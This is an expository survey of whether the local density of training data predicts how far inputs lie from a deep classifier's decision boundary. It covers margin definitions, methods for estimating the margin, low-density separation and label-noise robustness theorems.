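# Data density and the distance to a deep network's decision boundary

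## What is measured: distance to the boundary and density of the data

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. A deep neural network does this by passing the input through many layers of simple operations. Its last layer produces one number for each class, called a class score or logit, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The network divides the space of all possible inputs into regions with different labels, and the surface between those regions is its decision boundary. The distance from an input to the boundary matters because an input close to it needs only a small change to get a different label, and an attacker can make that change deliberately.

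Data are spread unevenly through the input space, so some samples have many close neighbours in the training set and others have none. Testing whether this density is related to distance from the decision boundary requires a definition of both quantities, and both are harder to measure than they sound.

### The boundary and two kinds of margin

Suppose each input has two features, $x$ and $y$, so it is a point in the plane, and there are two classes, red and blue. Let the red score minus the blue score be $3x + 4y - 12$. The classifier predicts red where this difference is positive and blue where it is negative, so the decision boundary is the line $3x + 4y = 12$. At the point $(4, 5)$, the difference is 20. The nearest boundary point is $(1.6, 1.8)$, at a distance of 4.

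The output margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest class scores. The input margin is the length of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class. Suppose the output margin is 20 and the input margin is 4. Multiplying every class score by ten raises the output margin to 200, but the decision boundary doesn't move and the input margin is still 4. A large output margin is therefore weak evidence that the input is far from the boundary. The literature uses "margin" for both quantities and also for distances inside the network's hidden layers, which Mouton (2024) notes as a source of confusion in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*.

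For a network with scores $f_1, \dots, f_C$ and an input $x$ with predicted class $i$, the input margin is the solution of a minimisation problem:

$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f_i(x+\delta) = \max_{j \neq i} f_j(x+\delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input. Its length is usually Euclidean (the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixels), though some researchers also use the largest change to any single pixel. The tie has to be between the two highest scores, because a tie between the third- and fourth-highest scores does not change the prediction and so does not mark a boundary. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) include this condition in their definition in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*.

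An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. For a correctly classified input, the input margin is the size of the smallest alteration that causes a misclassification. An adversarial example lies just past the decision boundary rather than on it. To get closer to the boundary, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, repeatedly halve the segment between two samples on opposite sides until the two class probabilities differ by less than a small threshold, such as 0.0001.

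Unlike the sheet of paper, even a small greyscale image has hundreds of dimensions, and the boundary can be close in a few directions but far away in nearly all the others. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, describes this as the normal state of a trained network: random noise has to be very strong before it changes the prediction, yet a tiny adversarial change can do so for virtually any input. The input margin is the minimum distance to the boundary over all directions. Some studies instead average the distance along a handful of random directions, which measures something else and gives larger numbers.

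### Three ways to estimate the input margin

With a straight boundary the margin is a single division. In the example the gradient of the score difference is $(3, 4)$, its length is 5, and $20/5 = 4$. The linear approximation applies the same division to a deep network, taking the gradient at the input itself:

$$\hat{d}(x) = \min_{j \neq i} \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\|}$$

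This formula takes little compute, but it assumes that the scores keep changing at the same rate as at $x$. It therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance, as two one-dimensional examples show. In both, the boundary is at zero and the point is $x = 2$, so the true distance is 2. If the score difference is $x^3$, the formula gives $8/12$, or 0.67. If the difference is $\tanh x$, which flattens out away from zero, the formula gives about 13.6.

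Both errors occur in real networks. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) compares the approximation with computed boundary points for a 12-layer network that sorts photographs of ships from planes. The approximation was too small by a factor of about 2 for images closer than 0.01 to the boundary, and by a factor of up to 20 or more for images farther away. Mouton repeated the comparison on two groups of ten image classifiers. The approximation overestimated the mean input margin of every network in one group and was nearly right in the other. In both studies, the approximation became less accurate as the margin grew. This is a problem for studying density, because if crowded and isolated samples do differ in their margins, the approximation will be less accurate for the samples with larger margins.

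Adversarial search instead looks for an actual input with a different label. DeepFool, a widely used algorithm, applies the linear approximation, moves the input by the suggested step, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. The boundary can be no farther away than the length of any alteration that changes the label, so the search gives an upper bound on the distance, and a poor search makes an input look safer than it is. In an example from Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, a common kind of attack, which maximises the network's error within a ball of radius 0.5, altered one image by 0.494, although a boundary point lay only 0.178 away. For another image, the nearest computed boundary point was 2.14 away, so the same attack could not have succeeded, and a researcher using it would have learned only that the margin exceeded 0.5.

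Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched for the boundary near 100 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and still describe the distances they found as an empirical upper bound. This bound may be looser for some inputs than for others. Where the scores are almost flat, gradients give a search little guidance. If isolated samples tend to lie in such regions, they could look far from the boundary only because the search did badly there.

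Constrained optimisation measures the input margin by using a numerical solver to look for the nearest point at which two class scores tie. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) count a point as on the boundary if the two scores differ by at most 0.001. They run one search for each rival class and keep the shortest distance. A solver may return a tie at which a third class scores higher, but the path to that point has then already crossed a nearer boundary, which the search for the third class should find. The method takes a lot of computation. With eleven network sizes, three random seeds, three versions of the training set, nine rival classes and 10,000 samples, the study had 8.9 million separate problems to solve, which it spread over 240 processor cores.

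Even so, a solver is not guaranteed to find the nearest boundary point. The problem is non-convex, so the solver can settle on a point that is closer than those around it on the boundary but not the closest overall. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared several solvers and found that they almost always converged to the same point, with one type finding a closer point for fewer than 5% of images. That is reassuring, but solvers that start from the same place can agree on a point that isn't the nearest. When Mouton modified DeepFool to take smaller steps and to step back after crossing the boundary, it found closer points on average than the constrained solver did. In this literature, "exact" means that the point lies on the boundary, up to a tolerance. The point may not be the nearest one, so its distance is still an upper bound on the margin.

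When computing time is limited, a sensible compromise is to follow the gradient's direction until the label flips and measure that distance, instead of using the gradient's estimate of it. In the ship-and-plane network, the distance measured this way was on average 1.06 times the distance to the nearest computed point, although for 7% of the images the search left the range of valid pixel values before reaching a boundary.

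### Density and the things that resemble it

Local density is how many samples lie near a point. The usual estimate fixes a number of neighbours $k$ and measures how far one has to go to collect them. If $r_k(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among $n$ samples in $d$ dimensions, the estimated density is

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{k}{n \, c_d \, r_k(x)^d}$$

where $c_d r^d$ is the volume of a ball of radius $r$. As *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) points out, the radius shrinks in dense regions and grows in sparse ones, so the estimate adapts to the data without an assumption about the shape of their distribution.

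The exponent $d$ causes difficulties with images. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, so increasing the radius by a tenth lowers the estimated density by a factor of about $10^{32}$. Such numbers are useless as they stand, and it is more sensible to compare the radii or rank the samples by them. A more serious problem is that 784 is probably the wrong dimension. Most grids of random pixels look like static, and researchers commonly assume that natural inputs lie near a much lower-dimensional set, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. Density along the manifold is the meaningful quantity, but the manifold's dimension must itself be estimated.

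A finite sample also produces spurious density peaks. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) compares the height of each peak with that of the saddle between it and the next peak, and discards the peak if the difference is small relative to the statistical error.

Density does not depend on labels. Neighbourhood purity, a separate quantity, is the share of a point's nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point. Research on classification difficulty often reports its complement, the share of neighbours with a different label, as k-Disagreeing Neighbors. The survey *How Complex is your classification problem?* (2018) calls this a very effective measure of how hard a single example is to classify. With $k = 5$, four points in the plane from an invented dataset of 1,000 samples show that density does not determine purity.

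| Point | Distance to fifth neighbour | Estimated density | Neighbours with the same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.0064 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.0064 | 2 of 5 |
| C | 5 | 0.000064 | 5 of 5 |
| D | 5 | 0.000064 | 2 of 5 |

Samples A and B have equally dense neighbourhoods. If B's nearest neighbour of the other class is 0.1 away, any classifier that labels B and that neighbour correctly must have a boundary between them, so B's input margin is below 0.1. A's neighbours do not limit its margin in this way. A study that recorded only density would put A and B in the same bin, and the bin's average margin would depend mostly on how many of its samples had, like B, a close neighbour of the other class.

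A sample is isolated if its nearest neighbours, of any class, are far away. C and D are isolated if their first neighbours are distant as well as their fifth. A sample in a low-density region is not always isolated. For example, two nearly identical photographs of an unusual object can be far from all other samples, so the density around them is low, but each has the other as a close neighbour.

Visual typicality, meaning whether an example looks to a person like a normal member of its class, differs from density in pixel space. Two ordinary pictures of a horse, one on grass and one on snow, may have very different pixel values, while an odd object against a plain white background may have many close neighbours because most of its pixels are white. Researchers therefore tend to measure how representative an example is through the behaviour of networks. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers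 in Machine Learning* (2019) uses several scores, including the model's confidence, the agreement of an ensemble of models and the change in a model's output when the example is left out of training. Prediction depth, a related score for difficulty, is the earliest layer from which nearest-neighbour predictions inside the network match its final answer. The 2019 paper also uses distance to the decision boundary as a score. Examples that count as typical by that score are far from the boundary by definition, so their distance from it is not evidence about density.

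### Pixels or representations, training or unseen inputs

Each of these quantities depends on the space in which one measures distance. Instead of pixel space, one can use the network's internal representation, the list of activations that an input produces at some hidden layer. The same sample can have completely different neighbors in two feature spaces. *A Novel Random Forest Dissimilarity Measure for Multi-View Learning* (2020) describes a sample that lies close to another class in one set of features and in the core of its own class in a second set.

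Measuring in hidden layers has advantages. In the feature space that feeds the final, linear layer, finding the nearest point where two classes tie is a convex problem, so *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) can compute the distance precisely, which cannot be guaranteed in pixel space. Density can also be estimated in hidden layers, and *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) locates density peaks there with the same nearest-neighbour estimator. But the scale of a hidden layer is arbitrary. As Mouton explains, multiplying the weights of one layer by a large constant and dividing those of the next by the same constant leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the hidden margin as large as one likes. Comparisons between networks or layers therefore need a normalisation, for instance by the overall spread of the activations.

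Measuring density in a hidden layer may also be circular. Training a classifier changes its hidden layers so that the classes become separable. If training also packs the members of a class together, then density in the hidden layer is partly a product of the same process that placed the boundary. A correlation between density and distance to the boundary would therefore be less surprising there than in pixel space, and it would support a weaker conclusion.

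The space in which the margin is measured affects how well it predicts test accuracy. Across eight groups of networks, Mouton found an average rank correlation between mean margin and test accuracy of 0.53 for margins at the first convolutional layer and 0.26 for margins in pixel space, using the same search algorithm. Input margins become better predictors when the search is restricted to suitable directions. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, take this as a sign that the data manifold matters. An unrestricted search can leave the manifold, so the nearest boundary point may be an input that no camera would produce.

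The choice of samples also matters. In earlier experiments on three small image datasets, Mickisch and colleagues found no significant difference between average training and test margins, although unseen inputs might be expected to lie closer to the boundary. Training pushes a network to classify its training samples correctly, and many of the networks in these studies classify all of them correctly. Unseen inputs are not part of that process and may have few or badly matched neighbours in the training set. Mickisch and colleagues did find that misclassified images lie considerably closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. Studies commonly leave out misclassified samples. Theunissen and colleagues measure only correctly classified training samples, and Paiton and colleagues only correctly classified test images. This is reasonable, since the distance to the boundary has a different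 meaning when the label is wrong. But among unseen inputs, the filter probably removes many that sit in mixed neighbourhoods, which would lower the average margin of crowded regions if they were included.

### The question and three views

The question is whether the local density around an input predicts its input margin once purity, the choice of space and the method of estimation are specified. One view is that training places boundaries in the sparse gaps between clusters, so samples in crowded regions lie far from them. An opposing view is that samples in dense clusters lie near the boundary and isolated samples lie far from it. A third view is that density is mostly irrelevant because the distance depends on which features the network uses and the direction in which the distance is measured, which is why *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*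 (2020) measures margins separately in a sequence of subspaces.

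## The view that boundaries run through sparse regions

The idea that boundaries avoid dense regions comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled samples and many unlabelled ones. Unlabelled samples show where inputs are dense but not which class they belong to, so they help only if density is related to class. The usual way to relate them is the cluster assumption, which holds that samples in the same cluster are likely to belong to the same class, though a class can consist of several clusters. *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (Chapelle and Zien, 2005) built on an equivalent form, low-density separation, which requires the decision boundary to lie where samples are sparse. The two forms are equivalent because a boundary through a dense region would split a cluster between two classes.

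If the assumption holds and a network's boundary also runs through sparse regions, a sample deep inside a cluster should have a large input margin, because any path to another class must first leave the cluster. Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, use handwritten digits to show why the assumption is plausible. An image exactly on the boundary between 0 and 1 would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write. They also argue that if objects formed a dense continuum, people would be unlikely to have divided them into classes. There are obvious exceptions, such as the division of exam marks into pass and fail.

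### A definition with density level sets

"Cluster" and "dense" are vague terms. Rigollet (2007), in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*, made them precise. Let $p(x)$ be the density of inputs at $x$ and $\eta(x)$ the probability that an input at $x$ belongs to class 1 rather than class 0. The best possible classifier predicts class 1 wherever $\eta(x) \geq 1/2$. For a threshold $\lambda > 0$, the level set contains every point that is at least that dense:

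$$\Gamma(\lambda) = \{x : p(x) \geq \lambda\}$$

The clusters are the connected pieces $T_1, T_2, \dots$ of this set. Within each cluster, a path joins any two points without the density dropping below $\lambda$. The cluster assumption at level $\lambda$ is that the best classifier's prediction is constant on each $T_j$. The labels within a cluster may still vary. For example, the assumption holds on a cluster if 30% of the samples everywhere in it belong to class 0 and the rest to class 1.

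Lowering $\lambda$ enlarges the level set and can merge clusters, which makes the assumption harder to satisfy. The assumption places no condition on points in the sparse regions outside the level set. Rigollet concludes that unlabelled data cannot speed up learning there, and measures error only inside the clusters.

The definition also gives a lower bound on the input margin. If a classifier makes the best prediction throughout a cluster $T$, its boundary cannot cross the interior of $T$, so a sample in $T$ is at least as far from the boundary as it is from the edge of $T$. The bound is zero for samples at the edge and does not apply to samples outside every cluster.

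The bound is weak when the cluster is narrow. If natural images lie near a data manifold, a cluster may be so thin that every sample in it is close to the edge in some direction. A boundary could then run alongside the manifold, where there are no data, and satisfy the assumption while leaving tiny margins. *On Minimal Variations for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Cabannes, Bietti and Balestriero, 2022) reports a related problem in a small experiment on points in the plane. One method penalised differences in a learned function only between data points, and the function could take high values away from the data, which the paper describes as a vulnerability to adversarial attacks.

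### Two Gaussian classes

A one-dimensional example separates what the assumption implies for crowded samples from what it implies for isolated ones. Two classes are equally likely, and each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation 1. One has mean $-3$ and the other has mean 3. If $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density, the density of all inputs is

$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi(x+3) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi(x-3)$$

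By symmetry the best boundary is at 0, which is also the sparsest point between the two means.

| Position $x$ | Density | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0044 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 3 |
| 5.5 | 0.009 | 5.5 |

With $\lambda = 0.05$, the clusters are the interval from about 1.34 to 4.66 and its mirror image, which together contain about 90% of the samples. The best prediction is constant on each cluster, so the cluster assumption holds. The assumption implies that the sample at $x = 3$ has a margin of at least 1.66, and its true margin is 3. If $\lambda$ drops below 0.0044, the two intervals merge into one that contains 0, and the assumption fails.

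The example also shows why researchers find the assumption attractive. When the density is known, Rigollet assigns each cluster the majority label among its labelled samples. The expected excess error inside the clusters is then at most $2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$, where $n$ is the number of labelled samples and $\delta$ is the share of all samples in the smallest cluster, reduced if its labels are mixed. Here $\delta$ is about 0.45, so 100 labelled samples bring the bound below 0.0001.

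The points at 0.5 and 5.5 are both 2.5 standard deviations from the centre of the right-hand class, on opposite sides. Their densities are nearly equal, but the point at 5.5 is 11 times as far from the boundary. A boundary in a sparse region is therefore far from the cluster centres, but isolated samples may be near it or far from it.

Averaging hides this pattern, because the mean of 0.5 and 5.5 is 3, which is also the distance at the centre. Since each class is symmetric about its own mean, samples at almost any density are on average about 3 from the boundary, and only the spread of their distances changes with density. A study that sorted these samples by density and averaged the margins in each bin would find almost no relationship between density and margin, even though the boundary is exactly where low-density separation requires it.

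This example suits the view well, but its most isolated samples are an exception because they are the farthest from the boundary. Between the two means, the density never falls below 0.0044, so any sample with a lower density must be in one of the outer tails, more than 5.7 from the boundary. About 3 in 1,000 samples are there.

Cabannes and colleagues describe the same arrangement in many dimensions, with two mirror-image Gaussian classes and a flat boundary halfway between them. The link between density and distance is even weaker in that case. With 784 features, a sample's density depends on its displacement from the class centre in all 784 directions, but its distance from the boundary depends on only one of them. Most isolated samples would therefore be isolated because of displacement in directions that don't affect their distance from the boundary.

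### Training methods that move the boundary

The boundary was given in the example, but a classifier has to learn it during training. Several semi-supervised methods add a term to the training objective that penalises a boundary where the data is dense.

A support vector machine is a classifier that, in its basic form, chooses the flat boundary with the widest strip free of samples on either side. The transductive version counts unlabelled samples too. With $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ as the score and labels $y_i$ of $-1$ or 1, a common form of its objective is

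$$\min_{w,b} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + C\sum_{\text{labelled}} \max(0,\, 1 - y_i f(x_i)) + C^*\sum_{\text{unlabelled}} \max(0,\, 1 - |f(x_j)|)$$

The constants $C$ and $C^*$ set the weight of the two sums. An unlabelled sample on the boundary adds $C^*$ to the total, and this penalty falls to zero at either edge of the strip. Placing the strip where there are few samples makes the last sum small. Because each unlabelled sample can leave the strip in either direction, the problem is non-convex and hard to solve. Chapelle and colleagues describe a procedure that trains on the labelled samples, labels the others with the resulting classifier, retrains on everything, and repeats while slowly raising the weight of the unlabelled samples.

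A wide gap between samples does not necessarily mean that the density there is low. *Learning Low-Density Separators* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2008) defines the density of a flat boundary as the integral of $p$ along it. It proves that, in one dimension, the midpoint of the largest gap between neighbouring samples approaches the point of lowest density as the sample grows, provided that point is unique. It also proves that no algorithm can guarantee a fixed rate of convergence for every distribution. Part of the difficulty is that gaps also arise by chance. Among $m$ points drawn uniformly at random from an interval of length 1, the largest gap is about $\ln m / m$, so 1,000 points with no clusters will typically leave a gap about seven times the average.

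Pavlidis, Hofmeyr and Tasoulis (2015), in *Minimum Density Hyperplanes*, directly minimise the density along the boundary. They estimate this density by placing a small Gaussian bump on each sample, and prove that as the bumps shrink, the solution converges to the boundary with the widest empty strip around it. But a boundary can always reach a lower density by moving into the tail of the data, where it separates off a few outliers or nothing and could lie right next to isolated samples. They therefore restrict how far the boundary may be from the mean of the data.

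Entropy minimisation adds the average entropy of a network's predictions on unlabelled samples to the training loss. For two classes, a predicted probability $q$ has entropy $-q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$, which is greatest at $q = 0.5$, on the boundary, and close to zero when the prediction is confident. The added term therefore penalises a boundary that passes through a dense region of samples. However, the method relies on predictions changing gradually. A network can also reduce the entropy by enlarging all its scores, which makes its predictions change more sharply without moving the boundary.

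Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, developed for neural networks, penalises abrupt changes instead. For each sample, labelled or not, it looks for the small alteration that changes the predicted probabilities most:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \; \max_{\|r\| \leq \epsilon} D\big[p(y|x),\, p(y|x+r)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of samples, $D$ measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the alteration $r$. During training, the method holds the first set of probabilities fixed as a target and adjusts the network to bring the second closer to it. In a two-dimensional example with a network of 50 hidden units, the boundary cut through a cluster early in training, and the penalty was very high for samples near the boundary. Reducing the penalty there leads the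 network to give samples in the same cluster the same label. Combined with entropy minimisation, the method gave the best semi-supervised results at the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

The penalty discourages a boundary within $\epsilon$ of any sample, whether isolated or crowded, and a crowded region has more influence only because it contains more samples. Once the predictions are steady within $\epsilon$ of a sample, moving the boundary farther away reduces the penalty little or not at all. The method can therefore keep the boundary away from the samples without making margins larger in denser regions.

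*Deep Low-Density Separation for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2022) also made low-density separation a goal for deep networks. Ordinary supervised training has no term that rewards it. Such training minimises the error on labelled samples, and Chapelle and colleagues explain that methods of this kind estimate the probability of a label given an input without modelling how the inputs are distributed. Density still has an indirect effect. A boundary through a dense cluster with a single label misclassifies many samples, so training strongly favours moving it. Once every sample is on the correct side, this effect ends, and the network can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its scores. The boundary's position within the gap then depends on other properties of the training method. In 2021, Baldock and colleagues found larger margins for easy, typical examples, but they did not measure density.

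### When the assumption fails

When classes overlap, the best boundary can lie in the densest region. Suppose the two Gaussian means are $-0.5$ and 0.5 instead of $-3$ and 3. The best boundary is still at 0, but the density there is 0.35, higher than anywhere else. This happens whenever the means are no more than two standard deviations apart, because the two curves then merge into a single peak. Density then falls with distance from the boundary, so the samples farthest from it are in the sparse tails.

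Enforcing low-density separation here would increase errors. Moving the boundary from 0 to 2 cuts the density at the boundary by a factor of almost five but raises the error rate from 31% to 47%. Chapelle and colleagues warn more generally that unlabelled data can make predictions worse when the distribution of inputs carries no useful information about the labels.

The assumption can fail even when the classes don't overlap. If exam marks follow a bell curve around 50 and the pass mark is 50, a single threshold classifies every candidate correctly, but it goes through the middle of the only cluster. A boundary anywhere else would misclassify some candidates, and the candidates with the most unusual marks are the farthest from the pass mark. A network that fits wrong labels inside a cluster can also have a boundary in a dense region.

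Pavlidis and colleagues point out that the cluster assumption is hard to verify with few labels, which is the situation semi-supervised learning is meant for. With a fully labelled training set, one can partly check the assumption by computing the neighbourhood purity of the densest samples. In the exam example, candidates with marks near 50 would have many close neighbours with the opposite result. In the example with means at $-3$ and 3, samples near the cluster centres would almost never have a close neighbour from the other class.

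## The view that dense regions lie near the boundary and isolated points far from it

The opposing view holds that deep networks generally follow the pattern of the exam marks, with crowded samples near the boundary and unusual ones far from it. A limited search found no study that states the whole claim. Mickisch and colleagues infer from the existence of adversarial examples that natural images lie near the boundary with high probability. This is close to part of the claim, but they mean natural images in general, whether or not they lie in dense regions.

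One can still argue for the view using work on other questions. Samples with different labels limit each other's margins, and wrong labels in a training set put such samples inside dense regions. For isolated samples, the best argument is that the margin grows in proportion to the size of the input in some networks.

### Samples with different labels limit each other's margins

Suppose two training samples $x_1$ and $x_2$ have different labels, lie a distance $D$ apart, and both get their correct labels from a classifier. If their input margins are $m_1$ and $m_2$, then

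$$m_1 + m_2 \leq D$$

By the definition of the margin, every input closer than $m_1$ to $x_1$ gets the label of $x_1$, and the same holds for $m_2$ and $x_2$. If $m_1 + m_2$ were greater than $D$, some point on the straight line between the samples would satisfy both conditions, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the limit holds for every network and any number of classes.

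At least one of the two samples therefore has a margin of $D/2$ or less. It also follows that a correctly classified sample's margin cannot exceed the distance to its nearest neighbour from the opposite class, provided the classifier also gets that neighbour right. Theunissen and colleagues call this distance the sample's absolute maximum possible margin.

The limit is close to the true margin for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the nearest training sample. *Finding Relevant Points for Nearest-Neighbor Classification* (Eppstein, 2021) describes this classifier's boundary as a set of flat walls, each halfway between two training samples with different labels. If a training sample $x$ has nearest opposite-class distance $D$, its margin is between $D/2$ and $D$. The upper value is the limit just proved. The lower value holds because every sample of another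 class is at least $D$ from $x$, so an input less than $D/2$ from $x$ is more than $D/2$ from all of those samples. The input is therefore closer to $x$ than to any of them, and its nearest training sample has the same label as $x$.

Where in this range a sample's margin falls depends on the classes of its neighbours. If a red sample is at 0 on a line and a blue one is at 2, the boundary is at 1 and both margins are 1. Adding a second red sample at 1.8 moves the boundary to 1.9. The margin of the red sample at 0 rises to 1.9, almost the whole distance to the blue sample, and the blue sample's margin falls to 0.1. A new neighbour of any class makes a sample's neighbourhood denser, but it can increase the sample's margin if it is from the same class and reduce it if it is from another.

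Inside a region with a single label, density may have no effect on the boundary. Eppstein calls a training sample relevant if removing it would change the predicted label of some input, and proves that removing all the irrelevant samples at once leaves every prediction unchanged. This could remove almost all the samples deep inside a cluster without moving the boundary. Eppstein expects, but does not prove, that smooth enough data in $d$ dimensions would often have only about $n^{(d-1)/d}$ relevant samples out of $n$. For a million samples in the plane, that is on the order of 1,000.

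If the classes are separate, denser sampling can guarantee larger margins. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, assume that each class lies on its own manifold. Let $G$ be the smallest gap between two classes, and suppose every point on the manifolds is within $\delta$ of a training sample. Their theorem then implies that the nearest-neighbour classifier correctly classifies every input within $(G - \delta)/2$ of a manifold. If $G = 2$, reducing $\delta$ from 1 to 0.2 raises this guaranteed distance from 0.5 to 0.9.

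Khoury and Hadfield-Menell contrast this with a 2018 result by Wang and colleagues for the case where even the best classifier cannot predict the labels with certainty. In that case, a vote among a small, fixed number of neighbours is not robust, because a single wrong or unlucky label can decide it. The vote becomes robust if the number of neighbours grows fast enough with the size of the training set.

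The upper bound on the margin therefore links density to the boundary only where labels mix. If a fixed share of the samples in a region have another label, making the region denser brings the nearest of them closer and lowers the bound. A distant opposite class does not ensure a large margin, because the margin can be smaller than the bound. Theunissen and colleagues found small margins for very remote noise images whose bounds were large.

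### Wrong labels in crowded regions

Mixed labels may be uncommon in clean image datasets. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, cite evidence that image classes are well separated in pixel space. But they also found wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a network that fits its whole training set must fit these too. If one cat in a dense cluster of cats is labelled a dog, the network must classify that image as a dog, so the cats around it have a close neighbour of the opposite class.

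How close depends on the density. Suppose there are $n$ training samples, the density near an input $x$ is $p$, and a share $\eta$ of the labels, chosen at random, are wrong. A small ball of radius $r$ around $x$ contains on average $\eta n p \, c_d r^d$ mislabelled samples, where $c_d r^d$ is the ball's volume. The probability that it contains none is about $e^{-\eta n p \, c_d r^d}$. Setting this to one half gives the median distance to the nearest mislabelled sample:

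$$r = \left(\frac{\ln 2}{\eta \, n \, p \, c_d}\right)^{1/d}$$

The distance is proportional to $p^{-1/d}$. In the plane, with 5% of the labels wrong, the median distance is 0.21 at 100 samples per unit area and 0.021 at 10,000. In higher dimensions, a hundredfold rise in density shortens the distance by a much smaller factor.

| Dimension $d$ | Shrinkage of the distance when density rises 100 times |
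|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times |
| 20 | 1.26 times |
| 784 | 1.006 times |

The relevant dimension is that of the data manifold, because the mislabelled samples also lie near it. The last row therefore probably understates the effect of density for handwritten digits. But even with 20 dimensions, making a region 100 times as crowded lowers a sample's limit by only about a fifth. A difference that small would be easy to miss among the other influences on the margin.

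### What the theorems on label noise guarantee

A theorem by Sanyal and colleagues shows when label noise makes a large share of inputs vulnerable. It assumes a set of $N$ balls of radius $\rho$ that together contain at least a share $c_1$ of the data. Each ball must hold at least $c_2/N$ of the data and only one true class. If the number of training samples satisfies

$$m \geq \frac{N}{\eta \, c_2} \ln\frac{N}{\delta}$$

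then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every ball contains a mislabelled training sample. Any two points in a ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so for any classifier that fits the training set, an alteration of at most $2\rho$ can cause an error on a share $c_1$ of the data. For example, suppose 100 separate balls each contain 0.9% of the data and 1% of the labels are wrong. About 102,000 training samples are then enough to make 90% of the data vulnerable, with 99% probability.

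Sanyal and colleagues add that if the data concentrate around certain points, smaller balls meet the conditions and a weaker attacker can do the same damage. Of the results discussed here, this is the closest to the claim that dense regions lie near the boundary. It requires label noise and a classifier that fits the noise.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, drop the assumption that each ball has a single class. They take any bounded region that contains a share $\mu$ of the data and count the balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. If that number is $N$, then

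$$m \geq \frac{8N}{\mu \eta}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

samples ensure that at least a quarter of the data in the region is vulnerable to alterations of size $\rho$, again for every classifier that fits the training set. Density enters through the proof. It considers the more common of two classes and discards every ball that holds less than $1/(2N)$ of that class's data in the region. The discarded balls hold less than half of that data, and each of the others is crowded enough to be likely to receive a mislabelled sample. The proof gives no guarantee for inputs in the sparse balls it discards.

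In one of their examples, the difference is very large. Most of the data is spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1, and the rest is packed into a small cube with sides of $\rho$ in one corner. Suppose there are 20 dimensions, $\rho$ is 0.1, the small cube holds an extra 10% of the data, and 1% of the labels are wrong. If distance is measured as the largest change to any feature, one ball covers the small cube, so about 42,000 samples are enough for the guarantee there. Covering the large cube takes about $10^{20}$ balls, and the theorem requires even more samples.

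The same arithmetic limits the theorem's use for images. For all possible 784-pixel images, the number of samples required would have hundreds of digits, yet label noise already has an effect with 50,000 MNIST images. Paleka and Sanyal also prove that no general theorem could do much better. They place samples at random on a sphere in $d$ dimensions and consider a classifier that gives the true label everywhere except at the mislabelled samples. Even with $1.01^d$ training samples, almost no inputs are close to a mislabelled one, because random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, $1.01^d$ is about 19 trillion. Fitting label noise therefore doesn't have to make a classifier vulnerable, even with a very large training set.

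### What happened when networks fitted the noise

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a simple problem. They took one image of a 0 and one of a 1, made 4,000 training samples by adding random noise to the pixels, and flipped some of the labels. They trained a small network on these samples and attacked it with changes of up to a quarter of the pixel range. When the pixel noise was moderate or strong, the network fitted the wrong labels, and its adversarial error rose with the share of flipped labels. At the highest noise level they highlight, the test error stayed close to zero across a range of flip rates while the adversarial error rose sharply.

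With very little pixel noise, the result was different and harder to reconcile with the view. The samples of each class were packed around a single point, so mislabelled samples should have been extremely close to clean ones. The network could not separate them and left the wrong labels unfitted, so both test error and adversarial error stayed low. The scaling formula assumes that the network fits the noise however dense the region is, but in this experiment that assumption failed in the densest clusters.

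On the full MNIST dataset, adversarial error also rose sharply with the share of random labels, while test error rose much more slowly. In the simpler problem, Sanyal and colleagues found that most of the images altered by successful attacks lay close to mislabelled training samples of the opposite class in the network's last hidden layer, as expected from the argument. Adversarial examples were far rarer early in training, when the network had fitted the clean samples but not yet the mislabelled ones.

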